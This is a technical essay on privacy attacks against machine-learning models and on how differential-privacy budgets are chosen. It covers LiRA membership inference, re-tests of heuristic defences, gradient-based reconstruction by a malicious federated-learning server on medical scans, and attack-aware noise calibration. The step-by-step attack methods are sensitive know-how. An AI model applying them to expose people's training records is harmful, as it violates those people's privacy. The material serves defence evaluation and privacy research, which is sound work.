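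A model that reveals only its predicted label for each record still leaks information about membership. The simplest attack predicts "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly, so its TPR is the training accuracy and its FPR is the test accuracy. For the CIFAR-100 network in the 2019 experiments, these were 100% and 16.8%. By the experiments' own measure of leakage, TPR minus FPR, this attack scores 0.83, higher than either of the two attacks the experiments used. The loss attack, which had access to the scores, reached only about 0.72. However, an FPR of 16.8% makes the simple attack a poor way to identify individuals.

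MemGuard's noise also failed to stop some attacks that read the scores. According to the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), Song and Mittal retested it with attacks that apply simple rules to the scores and found the defended models still vulnerable. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' tests, only differential privacy and a strong penalty on large parameters meaningfully reduced leakage, including for unusual records.

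### How LiRA works

Carlini and colleagues built the stronger membership attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), in 2021. Its main improvement is to calibrate the membership test separately for each record, and it doesn't exploit a flaw in any particular defence. For a target record x, the attack works as follows.

1. Train many shadow models on similar data, half of them with x and half without.
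2. For each model, take its confidence p in the correct label of x and convert it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)). The converted values follow a bell curve fairly well, which the raw confidences don't.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained with x and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Query the target model and compute φ for its answer.
5. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, answer "member". The threshold is set to keep the FPR at a chosen level, such as 0.1%.

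By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test has a higher true-positive rate at a given false-positive rate than one based on the ratio of the two likelihoods. LiRA only approximates this test because it reduces each model to one number.

Suppose a photograph is hard to classify. The average φ is 0 for models trained without it and 4 for models trained with it, and the standard deviation is 1 in both cases. If the target model gives 3.5, a confidence of 97%, the ratio is e⁶, or about 400, so the photograph was very probably in the training set. Suppose an easy photograph has averages of 5 without it and 5.4 with it, and the same standard deviation. If the target model gives 5.4, a confidence of 99.5%, the ratio is only 1.08. LiRA therefore ranks the hard photograph as the likelier member, while the loss attack ranks the easy one higher because the model is more confident about it.

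The table gives results on two image datasets and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. Its third attack, from 2019, uses a separate cut-off for each record, without fitting curves.

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 59.4% |
| Shokri attack | 0.3% | 1.6% | not given | 59.6% |
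| Separate cut-offs | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.0% | 56.3% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% | 63.8% |

LiRA's advantage over earlier attacks is larger at lower false-positive rates. At a rate of 0.001%, it found 2.2% of the CIFAR-10 members, while the best earlier attacks found 0.1%. The attack with separate cut-offs even ranks below the loss attack on average accuracy.

LiRA needs a lot of computation, but it is still practical. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 at about six minutes each, or roughly 26 hours in total. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models' training data had no overlap with the target's, and only slightly worse when the attacker guessed a similar but wrong network design. A defence tested only with the older attacks has therefore not been seriously tested at low false positive rates.

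Training with DP-SGD and a very small amount of noise reduced the LiRA attack to random guessing, although the provable epsilon was enormous. With one clipping limit, the noise lowered the model's accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.1%. This suggested that DP-SGD might be a good heuristic defence even when epsilon is too large to give a useful guarantee.

### Five defences tested again

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, followed up that suggestion. They took five heuristic approaches that seemed to preserve both accuracy and privacy:

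- HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then randomises its scores while keeping the classes in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set floor.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns about each record only from those that never saw it.
- Self-supervised learning first learns to describe images without using their labels, then trains a simple classifier on the descriptions. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.
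- Data-free distillation trains a model on the private data and uses it to teach a second model, which sees only synthetic images.

They tuned the defences to reach at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained 64 models for each. They first ran standard LiRA on ordinary images. They then attacked the kinds of record that each defence seemed least likely to protect, using attacks adapted to that defence where they had found one. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

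| Method | Accuracy | Standard test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
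| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |

The standard test understated the heuristic defences' leakage by a factor of 7 to 56. It also ranked them in the wrong order, with data-free distillation appearing the most private when it was the second least private.

A privacy test that averages over records can miss a complete loss of privacy for one person. Suppose a program only outputs whether Alice is in the training data, an example Aerni and colleagues call "name and shame". In a standard test on 50,000 records, Alice's exposure can raise the true positive rate (TPR) above the false positive rate (FPR) by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the program passes. Adding more records makes this gap even smaller. Reporting the TPR at a low FPR doesn't solve the problem, because the TPR is still the share of all members that an attack finds.

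The same thing happens with real models. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models trained without any defence to calculate a separate TPR for every image. The average TPR was about 4%, but the most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9%. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. A model that wasn't trained on a mislabelled image will normally give it the right class, so high confidence in the wrong label is strong evidence that the image was in the training set.

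Few developers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 vulnerable records, known as canaries, and ran the attack on those. With mislabelled canaries and no defence, 64 models were enough to come close to the result for the most exposed real image. Canaries can also overstate the risk to real records. For self-supervised learning, they were ImageNet images, which may be more unusual than anything in CIFAR-10. But a hospital's records probably include some patients who are just as unusual, and the average is a poor measure of their risk.

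Some defences passed because the attack used to test them was weak or badly suited to them. HAMP scored well in the standard test because LiRA relies on confidence scores, which HAMP randomises. When Aerni and colleagues switched to a label-only attack, the TPR on ordinary images almost tripled. In self-supervised learning, most memorisation happens before training uses any labels, so they attacked the encoder, the part of the model that turns images into numerical descriptions. They compared its descriptions of altered copies of the same image. For MoCo, this raised the TPR on ordinary images from 2.0% to 23.6%. That attack requires access to the model's internals. With access only to the finished classifier's outputs, the TPR rose to 3.6%, so the table's figures for the two self-supervised methods apply mainly to models whose internals are public.

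SELENA failed because its designers' privacy proof doesn't cover what its group of models reveals through similar records. The proof shows only that the group reveals nothing about a record's membership when queried on that record alone. If a mislabelled picture has a near-duplicate, models that learned the wrong label from the first picture can pass it on when the final model is trained on the second. The designers thought such pairs were unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10. Their canaries imitated these pairs and gave the TPR of 52.7%. That was close to the maximum possible, because the duplicate was in the training data only half the time. With the duplicate always present, the TPR was 99.7%.

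The original evaluations of these five heuristic defences compared them with DP-SGD unfairly. Such defences are usually justified as more accurate than DP-SGD, but none of the evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They typically used the basic 2016 method with budgets of about 4 to 8, even though the heuristic defences offered no guarantee. Aerni and colleagues dropped the requirement of a meaningful budget, added newer training techniques and tuned DP-SGD for accuracy. Their medium-accuracy version has an epsilon above 3,000, and the high-accuracy version one above 100 million. HAMP leaked the least of the heuristic defences, but the attack's TPR was about ten times as high against HAMP as against the medium-accuracy version, and HAMP was slightly less accurate.

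DP-SGD loses its advantage at higher accuracy. Increasing its accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% raised the TPR from 9.5% to 63.2%, which is worse than SELENA at a lower accuracy. Some leakage may be unavoidable at this accuracy, since a model may have to memorise rare examples to classify similar ones correctly. The good results at lower accuracy are also only measurements. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack that exploits the workings of DP-SGD and beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model. If someone finds one, the provable bound at an epsilon of 3,000 is too weak to limit the leakage.

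### Similarity scores for synthetic data

Companies that produce synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, often support their privacy claims with a similarity score instead of running an attack. A typical score measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record. The dataset passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than to other real records.

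This measures resemblance, not leakage. An exact copy of one patient's record among 10,000 synthetic ones barely changes the average distance, and synthetic data that look nothing like the originals can still carry information about them. Researchers had argued that data-free distillation was private by comparing its synthetic images with the training images by eye. The method trains a second model only on those synthetic images, yet membership attacks on that model found 72.2% of the mislabelled canaries.

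The privacy scores can themselves leak information because they are computed from the real data. In *On the Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) used repeated access to a data generator and its scores to recover at least 78% of the outliers in the training data. Making the generator differentially private doesn't prevent this if the guarantee doesn't cover the scores. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, automated privacy metrics are often meaningless, and a proper evaluation usually needs an expert to run the attack.

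### Membership attacks on language models

Stronger attacks don't always find a large leak. In the LiRA experiments, a small GPT-2 model was trained on the same text 20 times, which should encourage memorising. The attack still identified only 1.4% of the member sentences at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For larger models, training dozens of shadow models takes so much compute that most researchers used weaker attacks. When those failed, it was unclear whether the models leaked little or the attacks were poor.

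In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier attacks had failed only because they were weak. They ran LiRA against GPT-2-type models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using shadow models trained on a dataset of more than 20 billion tokens. The attack did better than guessing, which gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.5, but it stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Weak attacks therefore aren't the whole explanation for the earlier failures. One plausible reason is that a single passage has little influence on a model trained on billions of others.

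That is reassuring about the typical passage, but the area under the curve is another average, and a few passages could still be badly exposed. Hayes and colleagues also found no simple relationship between membership attacks and other measures of privacy. Running membership attacks and checking whether a model repeats its training text, as Google did with VaultGemma, therefore can't substitute for each other.

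*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio between a model's loss on test data and its loss on training data. Developers who lack the compute to train shadow models can monitor this ratio without running any attack. It could be a useful warning sign during training, but I would be wary of using it to approve a release or a privacy budget.

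## Medical imaging models trained with very large budgets

In the tests by Aerni and colleagues, DP-SGD with a budget above 3,000 leaked less than the heuristic defences, although its bound guaranteed nothing. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) trained medical models with budgets of up to a trillion. The models lost almost no accuracy, and a powerful reconstruction attack recovered nothing. The researchers conclude that if a small budget would reduce accuracy too much, a hospital should use an enormous one rather than train without differential privacy.

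### Three datasets and three attackers

RadImageNet contains more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes. HAM10000 contains 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which Ziller and colleagues sorted by whether the lesion needs immediate treatment. MSD Liver has only 131 CT scans, and the model must mark the liver and any tumour in each. The researchers trained all models from scratch, partly because pre-training on other patients' scans could expose those patients.

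Their preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), describes the attackers in more detail:

- The worst-case attacker has the target image itself and only needs to match it to the model.
- The relaxed attacker doesn't have the image. They have an algorithm that returns either a perfect copy or a failure, and must work out which it is.
- The realistic attacker runs the central server in federated learning, an arrangement in which hospitals keep their scans and send only gradients. This attacker has no access to the data but chooses the model's design and training settings.

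The table gives proven upper limits for the first two attackers. For the server, it gives the share of images that an actual attack recovered with a structural similarity above 80%. The scores for RadImageNet and HAM10000 are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The liver scores are Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the area the model marked and the true area.

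| Dataset | Epsilon | Score | Worst case | Relaxed | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0 | 13.2% | 4.0% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | no noise | 71.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.5 | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8 | 22.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
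| | 10⁹ | 52.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | no noise | 51.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver | 1 | liver 42.8, tumour 1.0 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| | 8 | liver 74.7, tumour 3.0 | 18.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| | 20 | liver 79.1, tumour 5.6 | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | liver 91.2, tumour 29.7 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | no noise | liver 91.6, tumour 28.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A strict budget reduces performance most on small datasets, because each record takes part in a larger share of the training steps and the same epsilon therefore requires more noise. The privacy guarantee applies to individual images. Some RadImageNet patients contributed several images, so their protection may be weaker than shown in the table.

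Ziller and colleagues argue that the usual worst case, in which the attacker already has the scan, is the wrong one for medicine, because such an attacker would learn little from finding out that the scan was in the training set. They think patients worry more about someone recovering the scan itself, since a reconstructed head MRI can show enough of a face to match it with public photographs. Protecting against the worst case reduces diagnostic accuracy, which they suspect is one reason hospitals rarely use differential privacy. A very large budget barely reduces accuracy and stops the attack they consider realistic, so they call it "negligent" to train without any formal guarantee. They accept that smaller budgets remain relevant where membership itself must stay secret.

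### Why so little noise defeats the attack

The malicious server puts a simple layer at the front of the model. Unit i of this layer computes Wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where x is the image. If L is the loss, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂Wᵢ = (∂L/∂bᵢ) × x

Dividing the gradient for the weights by the gradient for bᵢ therefore returns the image, pixel by pixel. The server sets the batch size to one so that no other image gets mixed in. This control matters because at the real batch size of 3,328, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images even without noise.

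On HAM10000, a privacy budget of 10⁹ corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the clipping limit C. DP-SGD adds this noise to every coordinate of the gradient. In a model with a million parameters, a gradient of length C has coordinates of about C/1,000, so the noise is about 20 times larger than the values it is added to, and dividing one noisy coordinate by another gives a meaningless result.

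An attacker who already has the image can do much better by computing its gradient and measuring how closely it aligns with the noisy gradient. This check combines evidence from all million coordinates, so a match stands out by about 50 standard deviations. Noise that hides what an image looks like can therefore still let an attacker who has the image confirm that it was used.

### One record out of very many

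A membership question has two possible answers, while a reconstruction has as many as there are plausible records. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, turned this difference into a bound. Let κ be the probability that the attacker's best guess is close enough to the record before they see the model. With delta at zero,

probability of success after seeing the model ≤ κ × e^ε

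If an attacker wants the four-digit number plate of a car in a training photograph and has no other information, the chance of guessing it, κ, is 1 in 10,000. An epsilon of 5 limits the attacker's success rate to 1.5%, and an epsilon of 7 limits it to 11%. At the same epsilon of 7, an attacker who is 10% confident that a record was in the training data can become more than 99% confident. The bound on guessing the number plate no longer limits the attacker once epsilon reaches about 9.2, where e^ε is 10,000.

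Better bounds exist for the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD. They use ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy. Balle and colleagues proved that success is at most

exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²)

as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ). Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, work directly from the noise instead. When every step uses the whole dataset, their limit becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √(2ρ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table applies both formulas to a ρ of 1.05, which corresponds to an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

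| Equally likely candidates | Success by blind guessing | Limit from Balle and colleagues | Limit from Hayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | none | 93% |
| 10 | 10% | 78% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.07% | 0.05% |

The protection depends on how little the attacker already knows, as it did in the emoji survey. If a witness remembers enough of the plate to narrow it to ten possibilities, the limit rises from 1.2% to 57%.

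The bound can be improved only a little when the attacker's list of candidates is short. Hayes and colleagues built an attack that picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the noisy gradients. With ten candidate photographs, its success rate came very close to the bound at epsilons of 1, 10 and 100. As with memorisation, epsilon alone doesn't determine the risk. At an epsilon of 4, the bound ranged from about 20% to 35%, depending on how much of the data each training step used.

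### Attackers who don't know the other records

The reconstruction bounds change the attacker's goal but still assume the attacker knows every record except the target's. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, keep membership inference as the goal and limit the attacker's knowledge instead. Their attacker knows only a pool of 2n people from which the n members were drawn at random.

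Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 people chosen at random from a pool of 20,000, half of whom have a certain diagnosis, and publishes the exact number of its patients who have it. If the target has the diagnosis, their presence raises the expected count by half a person, while the random draw makes the count vary with a standard deviation of about 35. An attacker learns almost nothing from the count, even though the hospital added no noise. But an attacker who knows the other 9,999 patients' diagnoses can subtract those cases from the count and learn the target's diagnosis.

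Lowy and colleagues define practical membership privacy with the same kind of inequality as differential privacy, but average over the random draw. They prove that if the practical epsilon is ε̃, an attacker facing even odds is right with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε̃)). The practical epsilon is never larger than the ordinary one and can be much smaller. For the exponential mechanism, which picks one answer from a list and favours better answers, it can be as low as ε/75 for some populations. An ordinary epsilon of 7.5 then corresponds to a practical epsilon of 0.1, which lowers the limit on the attacker's success from 99.9% to 52.5%.

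The factor of 75 is not typical. In one simulation, an epsilon of about 28.5 became a practical epsilon of 2.14, which still allows an attacker to be right 89% of the time. The practical epsilon approached zero when the records were very similar and rose as they became more varied. The calculations cover the exponential mechanism and a single release with Gaussian noise, so they offer an explanation for DP-SGD's good test results but no guarantee.

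The guarantee also weakens as the attacker learns more, for example from later releases about the same people, so it lacks the composition property of ordinary differential privacy. Lowy and colleagues prove that an algorithm can have a practical epsilon of 0.69 without satisfying ordinary differential privacy at any finite epsilon. They therefore present their measure as a way to interpret epsilon and advise against using it to replace ordinary differential privacy.

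### Reconstruction attacks that did better

Balle and colleagues also trained a neural network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's parameters. This attack failed against differentially private models, even at budgets so large that they hardly reduced accuracy. A year later, Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker the noisy gradient from every training step, and the reconstruction error at large budgets fell by orders of magnitude. Their attack began to work at epsilons between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

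Those budgets are at least 100,000 times smaller than 10⁹. Medical images are larger, and the attacker in these experiments knew every other training record. But the malicious server also sees every gradient, and with a batch size of one there are no other records to subtract. Some of the server's failure may therefore come from using a method that wasn't designed to handle noise.

Ziller and colleagues scored each image by its single best reconstruction. A server could instead combine the attempts from many passes through the data, as the attack on InstaHide combined many blends. Averaging over the 500 passes used for the liver scans would reduce the noise about 22-fold. That alone might not be enough, because raising the budget from 10⁹ to 10¹² reduces the noise about 32-fold, and the attack still recovered no liver scan closely at 10¹². It first succeeded at 10¹⁵, where it reconstructed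 39% of the scans with a similarity error below 10%.

Knowing what scans usually look like could help an attacker more. In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024), Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, built an attack around an image generator trained on real pictures. They found that such knowledge strongly affects how much an attacker can reconstruct, and that existing bounds model this risk poorly.

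Other attacks have worked at ordinary budgets, which suggests that reconstruction doesn't require an astronomical one. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes an attacker, weaker than the worst case, who targets image classifiers fine-tuned on 10 or 40 pictures. Stopping the attack required an epsilon below about 6 or 7 for handwritten digits and below about 16 or 42 for CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell severely. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) describes an attack on random forests (collections of decision trees) that recovered records significantly better than random guessing at epsilons of 1 and 5. Some of that advantage may come from general patterns in the data, which differential privacy doesn't hide.

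### How far the proofs reach

The simple bound κ × e^ε does not limit reconstruction at an epsilon of 10⁹ unless a record contains about 180 megabytes of completely unpredictable information. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) prove a more precise threshold in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*. Accurate reconstruction is impossible when ρ is far below d, the number of values in a record, provided that those values are sufficiently unpredictable. For records made of independent Gaussian values, the squared error is at least e^(−2ρ/d) times that of a blind guess, which is 82% when ρ is a tenth of d and 14% when ρ equals d.

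Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also built an attack that succeeds when ρ is far above d. It works against linear regression with noise added to the finished parameters, and they confirmed the threshold on ImageNet photographs. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so d is 12,288 and the threshold is near an epsilon of 13,000. Neighbouring pixels are alike, so real images have fewer independent values than pixels, and an attacker who exploits this can succeed at a smaller budget. The paper cites the medical results as evidence for large budgets, but its theorem supports budgets well below the effective dimension of the data, and 10⁹ is far above that dimension for any ordinary two-dimensional image.

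However, part of the 10⁹ seems to come from loose accounting. With 131 scans, a batch size of one and 500 passes, training on MSD Liver takes about 65,500 steps. At the reported noise level of 0.0054, each step that uses a scan adds 1/(2σ²), or about 17,000, to that scan's ρ. Multiplying these gives 1.1 billion, which would be the correct total only if every scan were used in every step. Each scan is used in about 500 steps, so a tighter proof could probably reduce epsilon to around ten million. This is below the number of points in a large CT scan, but probably not below the number of independent values.

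Bounds for DP-SGD itself have improved too. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) calculate a minimum reconstruction error from the training schedule and a sample of similar data. This bound holds against every attack, including one by someone who knows all the other records and the distribution the data came from. On four image datasets, the bound still ruled out perfect reconstruction on average at some epsilons above 10. The error can be measured in pixels or in features that reflect how people perceive images. But the bound applies to the average error over all records that could have been drawn, so an unusual patient's record could be much easier to reconstruct than the bound suggests.

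### What this means for choosing a budget

The "realistic" column in Ziller and colleagues' results is 0% at every budget. This supports their claim that some noise is better than none, but it gives no basis for choosing between a budget of 8 and one of a trillion. They also warn that future attacks could come closer to the upper limits and that their results don't justify arbitrarily high budgets.

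For RadImageNet, the gain in accuracy hardly justifies giving up the bound. Raising epsilon from 32 to 10¹² adds less than one point of accuracy, but it raises the proven limit on a worst-case attacker's success from 13% to 100%. At an epsilon of 8, accuracy is only about three points lower than when training without noise, and the limit is 0.04%.

Accuracy is harder to preserve on the small datasets. At an epsilon of 20, the liver model barely finds tumours, and at 10⁹ it does as well as the model without noise. A hospital with 131 scans therefore can't get both a useful tumour model and a meaningful bound from any budget in the table. But Ziller and colleagues report no accuracy figures between 20 and 10⁹ for either small dataset. A model with an epsilon of a few hundred or a few thousand might be nearly as accurate, and the newer reconstruction bounds may still give it a meaningful guarantee.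 That range is worth testing before relying entirely on a failed attack as evidence of privacy.

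## Setting the noise from a limit on attack success

A hospital that doesn't want to rely on failed attacks as evidence of safety can decide how much success it will tolerate from any attacker, then calculate how much noise guarantees that limit. The limit follows from the noise rather than from a curve measured with particular attacks, so a better attack can't exceed it.

The simplest version solves the Bayes formula for epsilon. If an attacker's 10% suspicion must not rise above 20%, the odds may grow from 1:9 to at most 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Epsilon can then be at most ln 2.25, or about 0.81.

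Lee and Clifton proposed a method of this type in 2011. They measured risk as the highest probability that an attacker could identify anyone in the dataset, according to *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (Zhu and Castro Fernandez, 2023). Zhu and Castro Fernandez instead use a score that compares the people in the dataset with one another. For a noisy count, someone with the diagnosis has a score of 1 + 1/ε and someone without it has 1/ε, because only the first person changes the count. A rule that nobody's score may be more than 10% above anyone else's then gives an epsilon of 0.1. In a study with 56 participants, those who saw such scores chose epsilon more consistently, though this doesn't show that they chose well. An epsilon calculated from the data can also leak information, so the method has a separate, differentially private version for publishing the result.

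*Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) treats privacy loss as a cost for which a study must compensate its participants. Suppose people who stay out of a study face an expected cost E from events such as a higher insurance premium. Joining a differentially private study raises this cost to at most e^ε × E, so a payment of (e^ε − 1) × E covers the increase. If E is $10, each participant should get $1.05 at an epsilon of 0.1, about $17 at 1 and almost $11,000 at 7. Epsilon must be small enough for the study to afford these payments and large enough to give the accuracy it needs.

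The formula is hard to use because somebody has to estimate E. It also gives payments that are too high at large budgets. If the $10 represents a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000, the payment at an epsilon of 7 is more than the entire loss.

### The trade-off curve

*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) sets the limit on the error rates of membership inference. An attacker can always reduce false positives by missing more members. For each FPR, the trade-off curve gives the lowest false negative rate (FNR, the share of members missed, or 1 − TPR) that any attack can reach. If the output reveals nothing, the attacker can only guess, and the two error rates add up to 1, which makes the curve a straight line. The further the curve falls below that line, the more the output can leak.

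Gaussian noise has a curve with a simple formula. A procedure satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ if telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 from a draw with mean μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. This gives

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For a single noisy figure, μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

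Suppose the hospital adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its count, so μ is 1. An attacker knows that the true count is 120 without the target and 121 with the target. If the attacker answers "member" whenever the published figure is above 122.33, the FPR is 1% and the TPR is 9.2%. No other attack has a higher TPR at that FPR. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) gives the same ratio of TPR to FPR, 9.24.

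The usual description of this noise is an epsilon of 4.38 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. To check it, put both numbers into the formula that connects μ with epsilon and delta:

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε × Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

With μ at 1 and ε at 4.38, the first term is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the second about 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, so their difference, δ, is about 10⁻⁵. A reader who has only the pair (4.38, 10⁻⁵) must use the general formula, TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Since e^4.38 is about 80, that reader can rule out only a TPR above about 80% at an FPR of 1%.

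| FPR | Highest TPR with this noise | Highest TPR that the pair (4.38, 10⁻⁵) leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.055% | 0.081% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 79.8% |
| 10% | 38.9% | 98.9% |

The two columns differ so much because epsilon describes a very rare result. A published figure of 122.33 is only about six times as likely with the target in the data as without. The ratio reaches 80 only for figures above 124.88, which occur about once in 19,000 releases when the target is present. The general formula has to allow for every false alarm having a ratio of 80. At very low FPRs, where only the rare figures count, the pair is nearly accurate.

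### Calibrating the noise directly

Suppose the hospital decides that no attack may find more than 10% of members at an FPR of 1%. The usual method is to convert this limit to an epsilon first. At a delta of 10⁻⁵, the general formula gives an epsilon of 2.30, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.76. With that much noise, the best attack finds only 3.9% of members, so the hospital has given up more accuracy than the limit required. Solving the Gaussian formula for μ instead gives Φ⁻¹(0.10) − Φ⁻¹(0.01), or 1.04. The hospital can then meet its limit with a standard deviation of 0.96, little more than half as much noise.

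DP-SGD has no such formula, because it takes thousands of steps and draws a random batch each time. Kulynych and colleagues therefore calculate the curve numerically and search for the right noise:

1. Choose an FPR, α, and the lowest acceptable FNR, β.
2. Pick a trial noise level. Take two distributions of outputs, P without the target and Q with it, that are at least as easy to tell apart as any two that training on neighbouring datasets could produce. An existing accounting method supplies them.
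3. For each possible output, calculate the privacy loss, ln(Q/P).
4. Find the threshold at which an attack that answers "member" for larger losses has an FPR of α. If many outputs fall exactly on the threshold, the attack picks "member" for a random share of them.
5. Calculate how often this attack misses the target when the output comes from Q. That is its FNR.
6. If the FNR is below β, try more noise. If it is above β, try less. Repeat until the two match.

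By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the attack in step 4 is the best possible one at that FPR, so the limit holds even for attacks nobody has thought of yet. It also holds at every lower FPR, since an attacker can't find more members by allowing fewer false positives. Computing the curve once takes about half a second, and the whole search takes about a minute for 10,000 training steps.

In simulations, the direct route needed as little as half the noise of the usual one. Kulynych and colleagues then fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to classify sentences as positive or negative, and trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. In one comparison at equal guaranteed risk, the direct route raised the GPT-2 model's accuracy by 18.3 percentage points. They got this figure by training models at several noise levels and calculating each model's attack limit both ways. As with the moments accountant, the gain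 comes from a better calculation, which shows that a more accurate model already meets a limit that the usual calculation seemed to rule out.

They warn against applying the same method to the difference between TPR and FPR, the measure of leakage in the 2019 classifier experiments. That would cut the noise by a factor of up to 3.5, but partly by allowing the attacker a higher TPR at low FPRs. With a limit of 0.5 on the difference, the TPR at an FPR of 10% could be about 30 percentage points higher than with the usual approach. This is a worst case, and the increase can be much smaller for Gaussian noise.

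A limit at one FPR can still permit some records to be published in full. For example, a limit of "at most 10% of members identified at an FPR of 1%" would allow a procedure that publishes each person's record with a probability of 9%. For procedures that can fail like this, Kulynych and colleagues recommend going back to epsilon and a delta far below 1/n. DP-SGD can't fail this way, because no attack within its curve can find members without some false positives.

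### Limits on an attacker's odds

An attacker may already know that someone took part in a study and want to learn their diagnosis. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) set epsilon for this case in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*. They compare the odds that a person has the disease if they are in the data with the odds if they aren't. The ratio measures how much risk comes from taking part. The data holder then states how much a release may multiply this ratio, for every value it could have beforehand.

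If B is the largest acceptable multiplication, the budget is

ε = ½ × ln B

The factor of one half arises because the attacker compares a dataset in which the target has the disease with one in which the target doesn't. Going from one to the other means removing one record and adding another, so the odds can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε).

The example uses a real study of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, with 1,095 participants, about half of them patients. In the population the study drew on, about one person in 800 has the disease. Before any results come out, a participant has even odds of having the disease and a non-participant has odds of about 1 to 800, so the ratio is about 800. An attacker who doesn't know how rare the disease is might assume even odds for everyone, which gives a ratio of 1.

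In Pathiraja and Reiter's illustrative profile, a release may multiply the ratio by up to 10 if it starts very low, 2 if it starts at 1, and 5 if it starts at 2.5 or more. These limits allow an epsilon of ½ ln 5, or about 0.805, for the informed attacker and ½ ln 2, or about 0.347, for the uninformed one. The data holder can't know which attacker to expect, so they use the smaller value.

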